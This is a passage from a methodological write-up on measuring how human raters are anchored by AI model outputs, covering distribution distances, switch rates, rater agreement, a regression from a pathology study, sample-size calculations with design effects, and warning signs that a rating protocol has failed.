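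| Distance from the no-candidates verdicts | 21 points | 15 points | The direction of the change, and individual changes that cancel out |
| Switch rate toward the candidates, and away from them | Unknown | 36% and 6% | What would have happened in the model-first order |
| Chance that two raters give the same verdict | 58.8% | 54.5% | Whether raters agree because they are right or because they read the same thing |

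Agreement with a randomly chosen stance is the best main measure because the team can compare it directly between judging first and seeing the model outputs first. But it still counts raters who learned something from a candidate as having followed it. Agreement may also fall because raters are defending their first verdicts, so a fall isn't necessarily an improvement.

#### Distance between distributions

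To calculate a distance, the team finds the share of raters giving each verdict in two groups, adds up the differences while ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

In the no-candidates group, 50% of raters recommend the truth and 50% recommend deflection. In the model-first group, 29% recommend the truth and 71% recommend deflection after reading deflecting candidates. The distance is ½ × (21 + 21), or 21 points, so at least 21% of the raters in one group would have to change their verdict for the two groups to match.

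The team has to calculate the distance separately for each stance. If it combined the raters who saw truthful candidates with those who saw deflecting ones, half of them would recommend the truth, just as in the no-candidates group, and the distance would be zero despite a 42-point effect. Small groups also differ by chance, so the team should shuffle the raters between groups many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

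*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) uses several distances to compare models with people, including Kullback–Leibler divergence and Jensen–Shannon distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if a verdict that occurs in the first group never occurs in the second. Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this by comparing each group with the average of the two. The simple distance above is easier to explain and is enough for a handful of verdicts.

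#### Switching toward and away from the candidates

The team should divide the number of switches toward the candidates' stance by the number of first verdicts that opposed it, and the number of switches away by the number of first verdicts that matched it. In the example, 36% of raters who disagreed with the candidates adopted their stance, and 6% of those who agreed abandoned it. The 6% roughly estimates how often people change their minds for other reasons. The 30-point difference is the effect of the stance in the rater-first group.

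Final choices are unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Final choices therefore need a baseline, as verdicts do.

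#### Agreement among raters

Anchoring can raise agreement among raters, as it did among Schroeder and colleagues' annotators. In the example, two raters who see no candidates give the same verdict half the time, and the most strongly influenced group agrees most. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of grammatical labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) warn that agreement may rise during "semantic drift", their term for labels shifting toward a model's assumptions.

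A successful protocol may lower agreement among raters. Schroeder and colleagues argue that higher agreement among people who saw the same suggestions is a good sign only if the model's interpretation is more correct than their own.

#### Questions with an answer key

On checkable questions, the team should also find out whether the protocol has replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. The result depends on the answer key. Baltay and colleagues first scored their students against the labels in a public X-ray collection, which had also supplied the AI's training data. By that key, the AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify. By the panel's key, accuracy on the other 27 rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. The panel's key wasn't certain either, because its members often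 disagreed before discussing the images.

With an answer key, a team can also check whether raters add information the model lacks. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate how well an ideal decision maker could do with the AI's decisions alone, then with the human decisions as well. Suppose the first figure is 80% and the second is 88%, so the raters' decisions add 8 percentage points. If the raters had only copied the model, the gain would be zero, however accurate their decisions were.

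### The regression in the pathology study

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring among 28 pathology professionals, nearly all pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images under a 10-second countdown.

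To count harmful advice, the researchers treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumor cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, a person who had been right alone moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. The study reports this as a 7% rate of "automation bias". But the 560 include cases in which this couldn't happen, because the AI was right or the person had already been wrong, so the rate among people who were right and saw wrong advice must have been higher.

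The AI also led people to correct 29 mistakes. By this measure, it did more harm than good. But the average error in the percentage estimates fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. If the researchers had been free to choose a measure after seeing the results, they could have supported either conclusion.

They measured anchoring with a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the final estimates:

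final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate + personal adjustment

The personal adjustment allows for people who generally estimate high or low. The coefficient of 0.44 means that, for a given first estimate, an AI estimate 10 points higher went with a final estimate 4.4 points higher. It is similar to an average weight of advice, but it can still be calculated when the first estimate equals the AI's. The coefficient was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, which suggests that people relied on the AI slightly more when hurried.

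The 0.44 is not a reliable measure of anchoring, because part of it may come from taking a second look. Suppose an image contains 60% tumor cells, a pathologist first estimates 40%, and the AI estimates 60%. On a second look without AI, the pathologist might estimate 50%, simply because the first guess was unusually low. The regression would attribute that improvement to the AI. No group repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how much of the 0.44 came from a second look. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that such coefficients are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser rely on the same information, as they did here.

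The coefficient was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. People may have recognized good advice, but their first estimates were also worse when the AI was closer, so a second look would have helped more in those cases even without the advice.

Random stances make a regression much easier to interpret. Let T be 1 if the candidates recommend the truth and 0 if they recommend deflection, and let F be 1 for the rater-first group and 0 for the model-first group. The invented results give:

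share recommending the truth = 29% + 42 × T + 6 × F − 12 × T × F

The 42 is the effect of the stance in the model-first order, in percentage points. The −12 is how much the protocol changes that effect, which is what the team wants to measure. Because T and F were both assigned at random, a second look or a shared source of information can't explain the −12. A full analysis would also allow for differences between raters and between messages.

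### How many raters the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in agreement with the candidates from 71% to 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting a real difference of this size. If every judgment were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.71 × 0.29 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.71 − 0.65)² ≈ 945

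The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a 3-point fall, from 68% to 65%, would take about four times as many judgments.

A rater's judgments aren't independent, though, because some people follow a model more readily than others. If each rater judges m items and the correlation between two judgments by the same rater is ρ, the team has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

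design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 items per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each group would then need about 3,260 judgments from 66 raters, for a total of 198 raters across the three groups.

| Items per rater | Design effect | Judgments per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 945 | 945 |
| 10 | 1.45 | About 1,370 | 138 |
| 50 | 3.45 | About 3,260 | 66 |
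| 200 | 10.95 | About 10,350 | 52 |

Giving each rater more items soon brings little benefit. Going from 50 items per rater to 200 triples the total number of judgments but saves only 14 raters per group. The test would need at least 48 raters per group however many items each one judged. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that the team should check in a pilot. If it were 0.10, the test would need 112 raters per group with 50 items each. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier data on their task and concluded that they needed at least 2,750 people.

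Judgments of the same message are also related. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how models yield to pressure on medical questions, applies the same formula to groups of 48 items that share a question. If every rater sees the same 50 messages, the results may not generalize well to other messages, however many raters take part. Drawing each rater's 50 messages at random from several hundred would help.

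Ignoring these links makes weak results look strong. Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models using toxicity ratings from people who had each labeled a batch of 20 comments. Distinguishing the models by accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them. To guard against this error, analysts can draw new samples of whole raters and whole messages from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result about a thousand times. The spread of the recalculated results shows how uncertain the original one is.

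### Signs that the protocol has failed

Some failures appear in the records long before the test is complete. The team should look for them in the first few hundred judgments.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters give nearly identical first answers | They used a chatbot, or the question has an obvious answer | Check the typing records, and drop questions that nobody disagrees about |
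| One rater gives the same first answer to every message | The rater is tired or has found a template | Shorten sessions and ask for fewer first judgments |
| Considerations are empty or say only "be helpful" | The prompt is unclear, or the rater has no view | Show an example from an unrelated topic, and make "I don't know" easy to choose |
| Switch rate near 0% | The candidates rarely oppose the first verdict, raters don't read them, or changing an answer takes extra work | Count only opposed verdicts, check reading times, and start with a blank form |
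| Switch rate near 100% | Raters enter a placeholder first, or the team sorts the two verdicts into different categories | Read a sample of both verdicts, and use the same sorting rules for each |
| Raters switch away from the candidates as often as toward them | The verdicts are mostly noise | Reword the question, and ask some raters twice before the reveal |
| First judgments drift away from the no-candidates group's verdicts | Raters have learned what the model usually says | Compare early and late items, and bring in new raters |
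| Far more raters quit the rater-first group | The writing is too much work for the pay | Pay for the extra time, or ask for a verdict instead of a full answer |

A switch rate near zero is the easiest sign to misread, because it looks like independence when the form may be discouraging raters from switching. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to enter the right number after marking one wrong. This supports asking for a reason whether or not the verdict changed. The team can test whether the form suppresses switching by not asking a random half of the rater-first group for a reason.

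Beck and colleagues also suggest watching for raters who accept or reject every suggestion. In a test with random stances, a rater who always sides with the candidates will contradict themselves on similar messages, which is easy to spot. But these may be the raters whom candidates influence most, so removing them would hide the effect the test is meant to measure. The team should exclude raters only for reasons it wrote down in advance, such as failing a comprehension check, and should report the result with and without those raters.
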